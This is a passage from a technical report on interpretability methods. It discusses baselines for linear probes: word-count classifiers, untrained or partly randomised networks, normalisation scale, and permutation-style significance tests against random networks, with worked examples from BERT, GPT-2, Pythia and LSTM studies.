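where $z$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, and a $d'$ of 0 is chance. The deep probes had a median of 1.35, the average input embedding 1.48 and the word classifier 1.73. These correspond to AUROCs of about 0.83, 0.85 and 0.89. Every probe and baseline therefore did well, and the deep layers had no visible advantage.

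These results don't establish that deep layers hold less information about authorship. Only 61 of the messages came from people, and the deep probes' scores, which ranged from 0.95 to 1.80 across models, overlapped with the word classifier's 95% interval of 1.44 to 2.06. The deep probes scored much higher on longer texts, but the word classifiers reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on those texts.

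Laubrock's main claim is that the models fail to use information available in their activations when they answer. Many of their answers were close to chance or even ordered the texts the wrong way round, and a probe is enough to show that the information is available, so the claim does not depend on beating these baselines. The baselines do rule out a different claim, that the models' internal processing was needed to make authorship accessible.

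Laubrock also trained probes in Gemma 3 models on newspaper articles, then applied them to the chat messages without retraining. The median $d'$ was −0.46, so these probes tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than the AI messages. Features that mark AI writing in newspaper articles can mark human writing in chats, so a high score within one collection doesn't show that a probe detects authorship in general.

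### Moral content and the words that give it away

Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on 37 checkpoints from the early training of OLMo-2 1B to find out when different properties become accessible. Each of the four datasets consisted of minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible. One contrasted moral wrongs with neutral acts ("She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman"). Two others covered sentiment and grammatical errors. The fourth kept the action the same but swapped a mild word to change its moral meaning, as in lying to parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother.

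A TF-IDF classifier on single words measured how easily wording alone could separate the classes in each dataset. The table compares its accuracy with the probes' average accuracy over all 16 layers.

| Dataset | Word-count accuracy | Training step where probes reach 0.70 | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or neutral verb | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.960 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.976 |
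| Moral meaning from combined words | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.769 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.774 |

Probes succeeded earlier on datasets that were easier to classify from word counts, and the two easiest datasets also ended about 20 points higher. Reblitz-Richardson reads the early result for morality as the point where morally loaded words become separable from neutral ones. Without the word-count column, the table would seem to support the much stronger claim that the model learns morality before grammar. The order of the last two rows is uncertain, because the result for combined words varied between steps 4,000 and 7,000 depending on the random split of the data.

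The combined-word dataset has four constructions, in which the moral meaning depends on the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles of the people involved. In a stronger test, Reblitz-Richardson trained on three constructions and tested on the fourth to see whether a probe could generalize to a new kind of sentence. The fourth shared almost none of the words that distinguished the pairs in the other three. On the finished model, the probe averaged 0.848, close to its 0.858 on familiar constructions, while the word-count classifier fell to 0.598.

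This shows that the probe did more than memorise the contrasting words. Reblitz-Richardson also concludes that the model takes moral meaning from context, but the result does not quite show that. A word-count classifier fails on words missing from its training data, whereas input embeddings can place such words near familiar ones. "Humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are all negative words, so a probe that had learned to recognise negative words could transfer to new constructions without using context. This explanation fits pairs such as "hungry" and "wealthy" less well, because giving bread to the hungry stranger is the moral act, and transfer reached at least 0.80 for every construction. But Reblitz-Richardson compared the transfer only with word counts. A probe on pooled input embeddings, with the same training and test constructions, would show how much of the 0.848 depends on the layers.

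### Repairing a dataset that layer 0 solves

If a probe on pooled input embeddings already scores near 100%, probes on deeper layers cannot score much higher, so the dataset cannot be used to test whether those layers add anything. The usual remedy is to rebuild the dataset so that single words no longer reveal the label.

Minimal pairs are a common starting point, but a pair that swaps one word turns that word into a cue, so word counts reached 0.86 on the verbs in Reblitz-Richardson's first dataset. Choosing milder words reduced the problem but didn't remove it. For the combined-word pairs, Reblitz-Richardson banned 47 strongly loaded words such as "murder", limited differences in length and required the two sentences to share at least 60% of their content words. Meeting these conditions took about five rounds of rewriting, and word counts still reached 0.63. Both sentences of a pair should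 also stay on the same side of the train-test split, as they did for the 0.63 result.

Pairs with the same words in a different order close the gap completely for any method that ignores order. Papadimitriou and colleagues' swapped sentences about the chef and the onion work this way. Where a dataset repeats the same collection of words or events in different orders, researchers can even calculate the best possible score without order. For each collection $b$, the best guess is its most common label $y$, so no such method can exceed

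$$\sum_b P(b)\,\max_y P(y \mid b).$$

The forum post *whack a mole with a broken hammer* uses such a limit for a model that follows events on an account, such as logging in and out. On the cases where order matters, a method that ignores order can reach at most 60.4%, and the probe reached 80.8%. This kind of limit is more convincing than the score of a trained text classifier, which might be low only because the classifier was too weak. But it applies only to methods that ignore order, and it is useful only if the same collections recur with different labels, because the limit is 100% if each collection occurs once.

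Another common fix is to use different words in training and testing, but a probe can still use similarities between the words. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, illustrates this by probing Gemma 3 1B for the sentiment of adjectives, using 144 training sentences and 48 test sentences. None of the test adjectives appeared in training, yet a linear probe on averaged vectors scored 100% at layer 0. "Glorious", for example, was not in the training data, but its embedding was close to that of "wonderful". A control with shuffled labels did not reveal the problem. This was an informal blog test with template sentences, so it shows a mechanism rather than a general result.

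Leung then made the labels depend on a combination of words. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" counted as positive, and "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative. No linear probe on pooled embeddings can get all four right, because it adds up a fixed contribution from each word. To get them right, it would have to score "wonderful" above "terrible" in the plain sentences and below it in the negated ones.

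On the new labels, accuracy was 50% at layer 0, 88% at layer 5 and 100% by layer 8. The design would make the probe fail at layer 0 in any model, but the later rise shows that Gemma's layers made the combination accessible to a linear probe. A non-linear probe might have found the combination directly in the pooled embeddings. The rise alone doesn't show that training was responsible, since random layers might also produce a rise.

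## Building a baseline from untrained networks

Leung's experiment does not show whether training caused the rise in accuracy across Gemma's layers. To test this, one would run the same probes on a network with the same architecture but random weights, keeping everything else the same. That network would still use Gemma's tokenizer, which is learned. Developers fit its vocabulary to a large collection of text, so even an untrained network receives most common words as single tokens.

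This baseline takes little compute because only the probes need training. Each random network requires one pass over the texts and one probe per layer. It is harder to decide which weights to randomise and how.

### Ways to randomise a network

| Scheme | What it keeps | What a higher score on the trained network shows |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw every weight | Architecture | Training helped somewhere, perhaps only in the input embeddings |
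| Use the step-0 checkpoint | Architecture and the network's actual starting weights | This training run helped somewhere |
| Keep the embeddings and redraw the layers | Trained word vectors | Training the layers helped |
| Redraw one layer | All other trained weights | Training that layer helped |
| Shuffle the trained weights | The values in each weight matrix, in random order | The arrangement of the weights matters as well as their size |

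Before training, developers set a network's weights to random numbers according to a recipe, usually a normal distribution with a small standard deviation such as 0.02. Redrawing every weight means following such a recipe again. Common software does this when a researcher builds a model from its configuration file without loading the trained weights. But the software's default recipe can differ from the developers', so a study should report which one it used.

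Some developers publish the network's step-0 checkpoint, saved just before training begins. Using it as the baseline removes any doubt about how the weights were initialized. However, it is a single random network, so it can't show how much probe scores vary with the random initialization.

A fully redrawn network and a step-0 checkpoint both have random input embeddings, so neither can separate the effect of trained word vectors from that of trained layers. A third network, with trained embeddings and redrawn layers, makes this possible:

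$$A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{random}} = (A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{kept}}) + (A_{\text{kept}} - A_{\text{random}}),$$

where $A$ is probe accuracy and "kept" marks the network with trained embeddings and random layers. Suppose the three networks score 95%, 84% and 91%, in the order trained, random and kept. Training then added 11 points, of which 7 came with the embeddings and 4 with the layers.

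The split can overstate how much the trained layers contribute, because random layers may scramble information that the embeddings already held. If a probe on the input embeddings (layer 0) scored 93% in this example, the trained layers would be only 2 points better than the embeddings alone. The input-embedding score is therefore worth reporting alongside the other three.

Researchers can also randomise only some of a network's layers. In *How Much Pretraining Does Structured Data Need?*, Fadlon and Bar (2026) kept the embeddings and a varying number of lower layers from two small language models and randomised the layers above them. On ordinary text tasks such as sentiment, each additional pretrained layer tended to raise accuracy. On tables written out as text, the benefit mostly stopped after the first layer. Fadlon and Bar fine-tuned the networks after randomising them, which let the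 random layers learn the task, so these results are not probing baselines. A probing study could use the same design with the random layers frozen.

The most precise version redraws the weights of a single layer at random and keeps the other layers trained. Comparing a layer with the previous one shows whether it makes the property more accessible, and redrawing it shows whether random weights in the same place would have done so too. The probe should read the vectors immediately after the redrawn layer. The trained layers above it receive inputs unlike any in their training, so a low score further up could result from their failure to process those inputs properly.

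A trained weight matrix can contain a few values far larger than the rest. Shuffling the weights keeps these values, while redrawing them from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread will rarely produce them. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* shuffles the values within each weight or bias matrix of its sound-processing networks, which destroys the learned structure but preserves the distribution of values. A shuffled matrix may still produce larger or smaller outputs than the original on real inputs, because training can align a matrix with the directions in which its inputs vary most, and shuffling removes that alignment.

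The amount of shuffling also matters. *Hierarchical Sparse Coding of Objects in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* compares several versions on image classifiers, whose layers consist of small pattern detectors called filters. One version moves individual weights anywhere in the layer. Another only rearranges whole filters, so the learned filters survive but feed into the wrong places in the next layer. This second version is a suitable baseline for a claim about how layers work together, but it is too strong for a claim that training produced useful filters, because it keeps those filters.

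*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of a layer's vectors as a possible baseline. This comparison is uninformative for a linear probe because rotation doesn't change what the probe can predict. If $Q$ is a rotation and the new vectors are $Qh$, a probe with weights $WQ^{\top}$ makes the same predictions as a probe with weights $W$ on the original vectors $h$, and the usual penalty on squared weights is the same for both. Rotation can test a claim about individual neurons, since it mixes them.

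### Initial scale and normalisation

Two networks can both have random weights and still give very different baselines. One reason is layer normalisation, a step that rescales vectors as they pass through a transformer. GPT-2 applies it before every attention module and every MLP:

$$\text{LN}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \text{mean}(h)}{\text{sd}(h)} + \beta.$$

The fraction gives the numbers in the vector a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The network then multiplies each number by the matching entry of $\gamma$ and adds the matching entry of $\beta$. Training normally starts with every entry of $\gamma$ at 1 and every entry of $\beta$ at 0, so these weights are not random in an ordinary untrained network.

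In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (2024), Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues showed how much the choice of starting weights can matter. They gave GPT-2 sentences that people had read in a brain scanner, took the vector for the last word of each sentence, and trained a linear regression, which served as the probe, to predict the brain responses. An untrained GPT-2 with the standard starting weights from the Hugging Face software library predicted the responses well above chance. They also tested an untrained GPT-2 with all its weights, including those for normalisation, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. Its score was not significantly different from zero.

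Changing the standard deviation alone made little difference, and activity still passed through the layers of the failed network. The small size of $\gamma$ probably explains the failure. Its values are typically near 0.02 instead of 1, so every attention module and MLP receives inputs about fifty times smaller and adds correspondingly little to the running total. The last word's vector is then mostly its own input embedding and contains almost nothing about the rest of the sentence.

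A mistake of this kind weakens the baseline, which makes the trained network look better than it should. It can also go unnoticed. For example, when Hosseini and colleagues predicted how long people took to read each word, both untrained networks did reliably better than chance. The safest choice is to leave the normalisation weights at their standard starting values, or at their trained values if the rest of the network also keeps its trained scale.

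The scale of the randomised weights matters most when a network keeps its trained embeddings, because training can make embeddings and layer weights much larger or smaller than they were at the start. If the random layers add small vectors to large trained embeddings, the partly randomised network hardly differs from layer 0 and adds nothing as a separate baseline. If they add large vectors, the word can become hard to recover from the network's output.

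Many studies draw the baseline's random weights at the same scale as the trained weights. Fadlon and Bar, for example, used a mean of 0 and the standard deviation of the pretrained layers. This tests whether the particular learned weights matter beyond their overall size. To measure what training added to the initial network, researchers can use the original initialization scale instead, since training also causes the weights to grow.

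### Random transformers and sparse autoencoders

A study of sparse autoencoders shows the effect of these choices. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to one recognisable concept, and they often judge these dictionaries with automatic scores. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the scores depend on the transformer having been trained.

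They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

- the trained model;
- a model with every weight redrawn, using the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained input embeddings and output matrix kept;
- the step-0 checkpoint;
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector for every occurrence of every token.

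The control removes all information about word identity, so it shows the scores obtained when the input contains no such information. The randomised models, by contrast, still receive a consistent vector for each token.

For the main score, a language model described the texts that activated a dictionary entry, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other examples also activated it. On the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and the control was near chance. The autoencoder also rebuilt the activations of trained and randomised models with broadly similar accuracy. The main score separated trained from randomised versions more clearly in the smallest models.

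The dictionaries from trained and randomised models differed more than their scores did. Entries from randomised models tended to respond to one particular token. One entry from the twelfth layer of a randomised model, for example, was active on the word "small" in all its top examples. Such an entry is easy to describe, so it scores well. In trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these broader entries also had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues found that a high average score is not evidence that autoencoders find something extra in trained transformers, but given these differences, they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra.

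The models with weights redrawn at the trained scale resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 checkpoint did, especially on a measure of the total size of the dictionary activations. Heap and colleagues suspect that the size of the weights explains this. Researchers who used only the step-0 checkpoint as a baseline would have found a larger difference between trained and random networks and might have attributed all of it to learned concepts.

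Linear probes are probably less sensitive to scale, because a probe can use larger weights when the activations are small. That fits the small effect of the standard deviation in the GPT-2 experiment. But rescaling the whole vector can't correct for a random network whose layers contribute too little or too much relative to the embeddings, because it multiplies both contributions by the same factor.

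### How many random networks to use

Untrained networks initialized the same way can give different results. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) predicts brain responses from ten untrained copies of GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model. In one experiment, the best layer was layer 0 in six copies, layer 1 in three and layer 19 in one. A researcher who had used only that last copy could have concluded that untrained networks work best around layer 19. In another experiment, the best layer was layer 1 in five copies, layer 2 in four and layer 5 in one.

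The same study chose the best layer separately for each untrained copy, which is the fair approach when a claim rests on the trained network's best layer. If a trained network peaks at layer 20 and a random one at layer 1, comparing both at layer 20 uses the trained network's best score but a poor score for the random network. That comparison supports a claim about layer 20, but not a claim that training made the property more accessible than it was anywhere in the untrained network.

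A handful of networks is enough to estimate the average baseline. If scores vary between random networks with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of five has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.9 points. Fadlon and Bar repeated each experiment with three random seeds. Heap and colleagues used five seeds, but only for the 70-million-parameter model, so the variation in their larger models is unknown. All the networks in a comparison should use the same training and test split, because different splits would add to the variation between networks.

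Comparing one trained network with many random networks shows how unusual the trained network's score is, but another training run might have produced a different score. A claim about what an architecture learns in general therefore needs several trained networks, however many random ones are used.

### A significance test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The paper reports a similar test of a language model, using 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and a BERT with random weights. A probe on the untrained network's averaged vectors predicted better than chance whether the reviews were positive or negative.

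The paper's remedy is a test that replaces chance with random networks. A researcher trains the probe on the real network and records its score, $T_{\text{obs}}$. The researcher then randomises the network $B$ times, trains a new probe each time and records the scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1},$$

where the count is the number of random networks that scored at least as high as the real one. If 3 out of 100 did, $p = 4/101$, or about 0.04.

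The added 1 counts the real network as one more member of the group. If training made no difference to the score, the real network would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B + 1$ networks, so its chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less would be at most 5%. Without the added 1, a researcher whose real network beat all ten random networks would report a p-value of zero.

The formula controls the false-positive rate for any $B$, but $B$ limits how small the p-value can get. Even if the real network beats every random one, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 random networks and 0.0099 for 100.

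This limit becomes a problem when a study tests many layers. With twelve independent tests at the 0.05 level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. Layers of one network are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{12} \approx 0.0042.$$

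With 100 random networks, no layer can reach this threshold, however good its score. If none of the random networks matches the trained one, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, and $B$ must be at least 239 to reach the threshold. If one does, the p-value is $2/(B+1)$ and $B$ must be at least 479. Including layer 0 as a thirteenth test raises the minimum from 239 to 259.

Researchers can use fewer random networks by keeping only each one's highest score across all layers and comparing every layer of the trained network with these highest scores. This already accounts for the number of layers, so no further correction is needed and 19 random networks can be enough to reach a p-value of 0.05. The drawback is that every trained layer must beat the random networks' highest scores, whichever layer those come from. A trained middle layer might score far above random middle layers and still fail the test because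 random networks do well at layer 1.

A p-value also doesn't measure the size of the difference. If random networks all score between 70.0% and 70.4%, a trained network that scores 70.6% will pass the test. A study should therefore also report the gap in percentage points and the range of the random scores.

### The sentiment and part-of-speech results

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to BERT, with 100 random networks for each task. Every layer beat guessing at sentiment, but none beat the random networks. For part of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The sentiment probes are linear and take as input each layer's vectors, averaged over an IMDb sentence. They use 1,000 sentences and ten-fold cross-validation, in which each probe trains on nine tenths of the data and predicts the rest.

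For part of speech, the probes labeled individual words in 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text. They were most accurate in the middle layers, but even there they outperformed the random networks by a much smaller margin than they outperformed always choosing the most common tag.

With 100 random networks, the p-value cannot fall below 0.0099, so no layer in the part-of-speech result could have passed a Bonferroni correction for twelve tests at 0.05. The paper must have used a more lenient threshold. The evidence for any single middle layer is therefore weaker than if that layer alone had been chosen in advance, although it is somewhat reassuring that several neighbouring layers passed together.

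The paper doesn't specify exactly which parts of the trained model the random networks kept. For both tasks it refers to random reinitialisations of the model, which suggests that the input embeddings were random as well as the layers. It mentions fixed embeddings only for its separate experiment on place names. If the embeddings were random, some of the middle layers' advantage on part of speech could come from BERT's trained word embeddings.

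The pattern across layers hints that the random networks kept BERT's trained embeddings, but it is not conclusive. BERT's earliest layers did not beat the random networks. With kept embeddings, a tie at layer 0 would be inevitable because both networks would have identical vectors there. One would expect BERT's earliest layers to beat fully random networks, since trained embeddings help a probe tag words that were missing from its training data and random ones do not. But fully random networks could still do well, because most words in a test sentence also occur in the training sentences, and a probe can learn their usual tags from random vectors. Running both kinds of random network would easily settle the question.

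### What small samples do to the test

A test with little data can miss a real difference. If a probe's true accuracy is 70%, its measured accuracy on 1,000 sentences has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}.$$

The gap between two networks can have a standard error of up to about 2 points, so a 2- or 3-point advantage for trained BERT would often not be statistically significant. With 25,000 sentences, the standard error of each score would fall to 0.3 points.

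Using more random networks allows smaller p-values and a more accurate estimate of the random scores, but it does not reduce the noise in the trained network's own score. A study with 1,000 random networks and 1,000 sentences could still easily miss a gap of 2 points.

Small samples also make the probe less accurate. A BERT-base vector has 768 numbers, so a linear probe for positive and negative sentiment has 769 adjustable parameters. In ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 sentences, it learns them from 900 examples. Without a regularization penalty, the probe fits a lot of noise and does poorly on new sentences, whichever network the vectors come from. This can hide an advantage that would appear with more data. Kunz and Kuhlmann compared two layers of BERT and found that which one scored higher could depend on the amount of training data.

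The part-of-speech experiment used half as many sentences but probably had more statistical power, because every word has a label and 500 sentences contain several thousand words. This may partly explain why some layers were significant in that experiment and none were in the sentiment experiment, so the two results don't show that BERT's training helps more with grammar than with sentiment. The later layers' lead on sentiment might also have been significant with a larger sample.

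### What a tie means

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against treating a tie between trained and random networks as evidence that the information is absent. In the part-of-speech experiment, the probe scores show that BERT's early and late layers contain plenty of information about the tags. But much of it is already available to a linear probe in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The random networks show how much of the score is possible without training the layers, and the paper focuses on how much higher the trained network scores.

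A tie is therefore evidence against the claim that training made the property more accessible to this probe, but it is strong evidence only if the test could have detected a meaningful difference. To argue that training added little, a researcher can choose a margin in advance, say 2 points, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within it. If the interval runs from −1 to 6 points, the data are compatible with both no benefit and a substantial one, and the study was too small to distinguish them.

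The choice of task can also make the test more informative. In contrast to part of speech, the paper suggests a task whose labels a linear probe cannot read from the tokens. The sentences with swapped subjects and objects come close to this. When less of the answer is available in the words themselves, a trained network's score can better reflect what its layers learned.

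## Why untrained networks score well

Networks with random weights often score well on probing tasks that seem to require grammar. *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) reports this from experiments with ten tasks on networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector.

One of their networks was a BiLSTM. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time, updating a vector called its hidden state. A BiLSTM joins the states of two LSTMs, one reading forwards and the other backwards. To get a single vector for the sentence, the BiLSTM-max version takes the largest value of each entry across all the words. Conneau and colleagues trained copies of this network on different tasks, such as translation, and left one copy with random weights. Every copy received the same trained fastText word vectors, so the copy they call untrained is, in this report's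 terms, a partly randomised network.

The table gives probe accuracy on four of the tasks. The probes had 100,000 labelled sentences for training.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Majority class | Averaged word vectors | Untrained BiLSTM-max | BiLSTM-max trained on English–German translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree depth | Number of levels in the sentence's parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 |
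| Subject number | Whether the main subject is singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.9 |
| Odd word out | Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 |
| Word content | Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 |

Averaged word vectors already do well on subject number because in 75.9% of the test sentences the subject has the same number as most of the sentence's nouns, so a probe can often answer without finding the subject. Random layers account for 9.1 of the 15.2 points by which the translation network beat averaged word vectors on tree depth, and for 3.7 of the 8.8 points on subject number. On word content the order is reversed, with averaged word vectors scoring highest and the translation network lowest. Training for translation made the words much harder to recover.

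Random weights do not help in every architecture. Conneau and colleagues also tested an untrained convolutional network, which combines each word with its close neighbours. It scored below averaged word vectors on six of the ten tasks, including tree depth (30.3) and subject number (72.2).

### The odd-word result

The score of 73.3 on odd words is the strangest in the table. One modified sentence ends "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where the original had "ploy". Detecting the replaced word seems to require understanding what the sentence means, yet the random network did as well as the trained one. Conneau and colleagues pointed out that word position should not help either, since the replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence. They suspected some other bias in the architecture and left the question open.

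In their own results, six of the seven trained versions of BiLSTM-max scored between 73.2 and 73.6, although their training ranged from copying sentences to predicting parse trees. BiLSTM-last, which uses the last hidden state instead of the maximum, never scored above 55.6, with or without training. Six such different kinds of training are unlikely to have all produced the same ability to notice odd words, so the similar scores more probably come from something about the max-pooling step.

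The result also did not recur in a different set-up. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) ran the same ten tasks on a random BiLSTM with trained GloVe word vectors. It scored 49.7 on the odd-word task, which is chance, and a trained BiLSTM-max scored only 53.0. The type of probe does not explain the difference, because Conneau and colleagues got 73.0 from their untrained network with a linear probe too.

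Wieting and Kiela warn that padding, pooling and sorting can favour some methods by accident. Software usually processes sentences in batches and pads the shorter ones with filler symbols. If max-pooling includes the filler, a sentence's vector can depend on how long the other sentences in its batch are. The vectors could then leak the labels if the software sorted sentences so that those with the same label tended to share a batch. Padding is therefore a plausible explanation for the odd-word score, but the failed replication doesn't prove it, because the two experiments also differed in word vectors and network size. Until someone isolates the cause, the score is poor evidence that untrained networks detect anything about meaning.

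Some of the other gains also shrank. On tree depth, Wieting and Kiela's random BiLSTM beat averaged word vectors by 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 in the original study. On detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, it scored 55.2, compared with 70.6 in the original. On subject number, its gain of 6.0 points was slightly larger than the original gain. So random layers make some sentence properties more accessible, but the original scores may overstate the effect.

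### Random matrices nearly preserve distances

The first step in explaining these gains is to see why random weights do so little damage to the word vectors they receive. Suppose a layer multiplies every vector by a matrix $R$ with $k$ rows, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/k$. For two word vectors $x$ and $y$, each entry of $R(x-y)$ is then a normal random number with variance $\lVert x-y\rVert^2/k$. Adding up the squares of all $k$ entries gives

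$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Rx-Ry\rVert^2 = \lVert x-y\rVert^2.$$

The squared distance is therefore right on average, with a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/k}$. With $k = 512$ rows this is about 6%, so the distance typically changes by about 3%. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the number of rows needed to keep every distance in a collection of points within a given percentage of its original value grows only with the logarithm of the number of points.

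If trained word vectors place "city" near "town", multiplying them by a random matrix $R$ leaves them near each other, so what a probe learns about one can still apply to the other. But a random matrix alone can't make any more information accessible to a linear probe, because a probe with weights $WR$ on the original vector $x$ makes the same predictions as one with weights $W$ on $Rx$.

Wieting and Kiela nevertheless found that randomly projected word vectors made a better baseline than the original vectors. They multiplied each word's 300-number vector by a random matrix to get 4,096 numbers, then pooled the results over the sentence. This raised accuracy at classifying questions by type from 81.5% to 88.8%. The argument above would still apply if they had only averaged the projected vectors, because the average of $Rx$ is $R$ times the average of $x$. Improvements like this must come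 from a non-linear step, such as max-pooling, or from the way regularisation treats a larger vector. They recommend giving the baseline as many dimensions as the network under study, since a probe on a larger vector also has more adjustable parameters.

### Random non-linear features

A non-linear function can make a property accessible to a linear probe even when its weights are random. Leung's negation experiment illustrates this, because no linear probe on pooled embeddings could solve it. Let $a$ be 1 for "wonderful" and −1 for "terrible", and let $b$ be 1 for a plain sentence and −1 for one with "not". The sentence is positive when $a$ and $b$ are equal.

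Now add one random feature, which multiplies $a$ and $b$ by arbitrary weights and replaces negative results with zero, as many networks do:

$$f = \max(0,\; 0.7a + 0.6b).$$

A linear probe on $a$, $b$ and $f$ can use the score $1.6f - 0.5a - 0.5b$ and call everything above 0.5 positive.

| Phrase | $a$ | $b$ | $f$ | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.08 | positive |
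| not terrible | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1.00 | positive |
| not wonderful | 1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.16 | negative |
| terrible | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | negative |

Any two non-zero weights in place of 0.7 and 0.6 would also make the four phrases separable, although the probe would need different weights. The random feature responds to a combination of $a$ and $b$ but contains no knowledge of negation. The probe learns from the labels how to use the feature.

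Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how common such separability is. There are $2^N$ ways to give $N$ points one of two labels. If the points have $d$ coordinates and no special alignment, the number of labellings that a linear probe can reproduce perfectly is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

A linear probe can produce 14 of the 16 labellings of four points with two coordinates, all except the negation labels and their reverse. A third coordinate makes all 16 possible, but it has to be a non-linear function of the first two, because otherwise the points stay in the same plane.

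The formula also implies that a linear probe on 768 coordinates can perfectly fit any labelling of up to 769 training examples, and half of all labellings of 1,538 examples. It can do this even when the labels are arbitrary, which is why researchers check a probe's selectivity. Random features therefore make it easier for a probe both to fit a real pattern and to memorise its training examples, and we can distinguish the two only by using test data.

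### How neighbouring words reach each position

Neither mechanism explains how a word's vector comes to reflect its neighbours. In a recurrent network, the hidden state carries them along. A simplified version without gates or non-linear functions is

$$h_t = x_t + R\,h_{t-1},$$

where $x_t$ is the vector of the current word, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state and $R$ is a random matrix.

Take "is blind" and "can blind", and give each word a vector of two numbers: $(1,0)$ for "is", $(0,1)$ for "can" and $(1,1)$ for "blind". Let the random matrix be

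$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.3 & -0.8\\ 0.5 & 0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

After "is", the hidden state for "blind" is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}+R\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.3\\1.5\end{pmatrix},$$

and after "can" it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}+R\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\1.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two occurrences of "blind" have the same vector at layer 0, but their hidden states differ, and a probe can label the word an adjective whenever the first number in its hidden state is above 0.75. $R$ was not fitted to English, but it adds information about the previous word to the vector in a consistent way, so the probe can learn the grammar from the labelled examples.

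The matrix also preserves word order. Adding up the word vectors gives $(1,2)$ for both "can blind" and "blind can", but the final hidden states are $(0.2, 1.4)$ and $(-0.5, 1.9)$. In "can easily blind", the network multiplies the vector for "can" by $R$ twice instead of once, so "can" contributes $(-0.56,-0.24)$ to the final state instead of $(-0.8,0.4)$. A word's contribution therefore depends on its distance from the end of the sequence, which Conneau and colleagues describe as a form of positional encoding.

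These traces fade in an LSTM because of its forget gates, which control how much of the old state it keeps at each step. With small random weights and no bias, the gates stay close to 0.5, so a word's trace roughly halves with every further word. That fits the untrained BiLSTM's scores on word content, which were 43.8 using the last hidden state and 88.8 using the maximum over all words. In an untrained network, max-pooling draws fairly evenly on every position, though somewhat more on the first and last, according to an appendix to *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (2017).

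In an untrained transformer, attention weights start out nearly equal, so each attention module adds something close to a plain average of the available words to a running total that also keeps the token's own embedding. Each word's trace in this average does not fade with distance, but it gets smaller as the text gets longer, and the average alone doesn't indicate which word was beside the token. Results about neighbouring words in untrained LSTMs may therefore not hold to the same degree for untrained transformers.

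### Reservoir computing

Engineers have long used fixed random networks. In reservoir computing, they feed a sequence of inputs into a random recurrent network, called the reservoir, and train only a simple readout, usually linear, to make predictions from the reservoir's state. Probing an untrained network is the same procedure with a different aim, and the probe is the readout. Reservoir computing has worked for speech recognition and time-series prediction, so a good probing score from an untrained recurrent network is less surprising than it first seems.

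Reservoir designers choose the scale of the random weights carefully. In an echo state network, a common kind of reservoir, the influence of old inputs has to fade so that the network's state depends on recent input and not on its initial state. The usual method is to keep the largest absolute eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix below 1. In the example above, it is about 0.72.

Wieting and Kiela compared echo state networks with two trained sentence encoders. InferSent is a BiLSTM-max trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. SkipThought was trained for about a month to predict neighbouring sentences. On ten practical tasks such as sentiment and paraphrase detection, the best random encoder was on average only 1.7 points behind InferSent and 0.4 points ahead of SkipThought. SkipThought used older word vectors, which gave the random encoders an advantage in that comparison.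 In detecting swapped neighbouring words, the echo state network scored 62.9, above InferSent (57.3) but below SkipThought (69.4).

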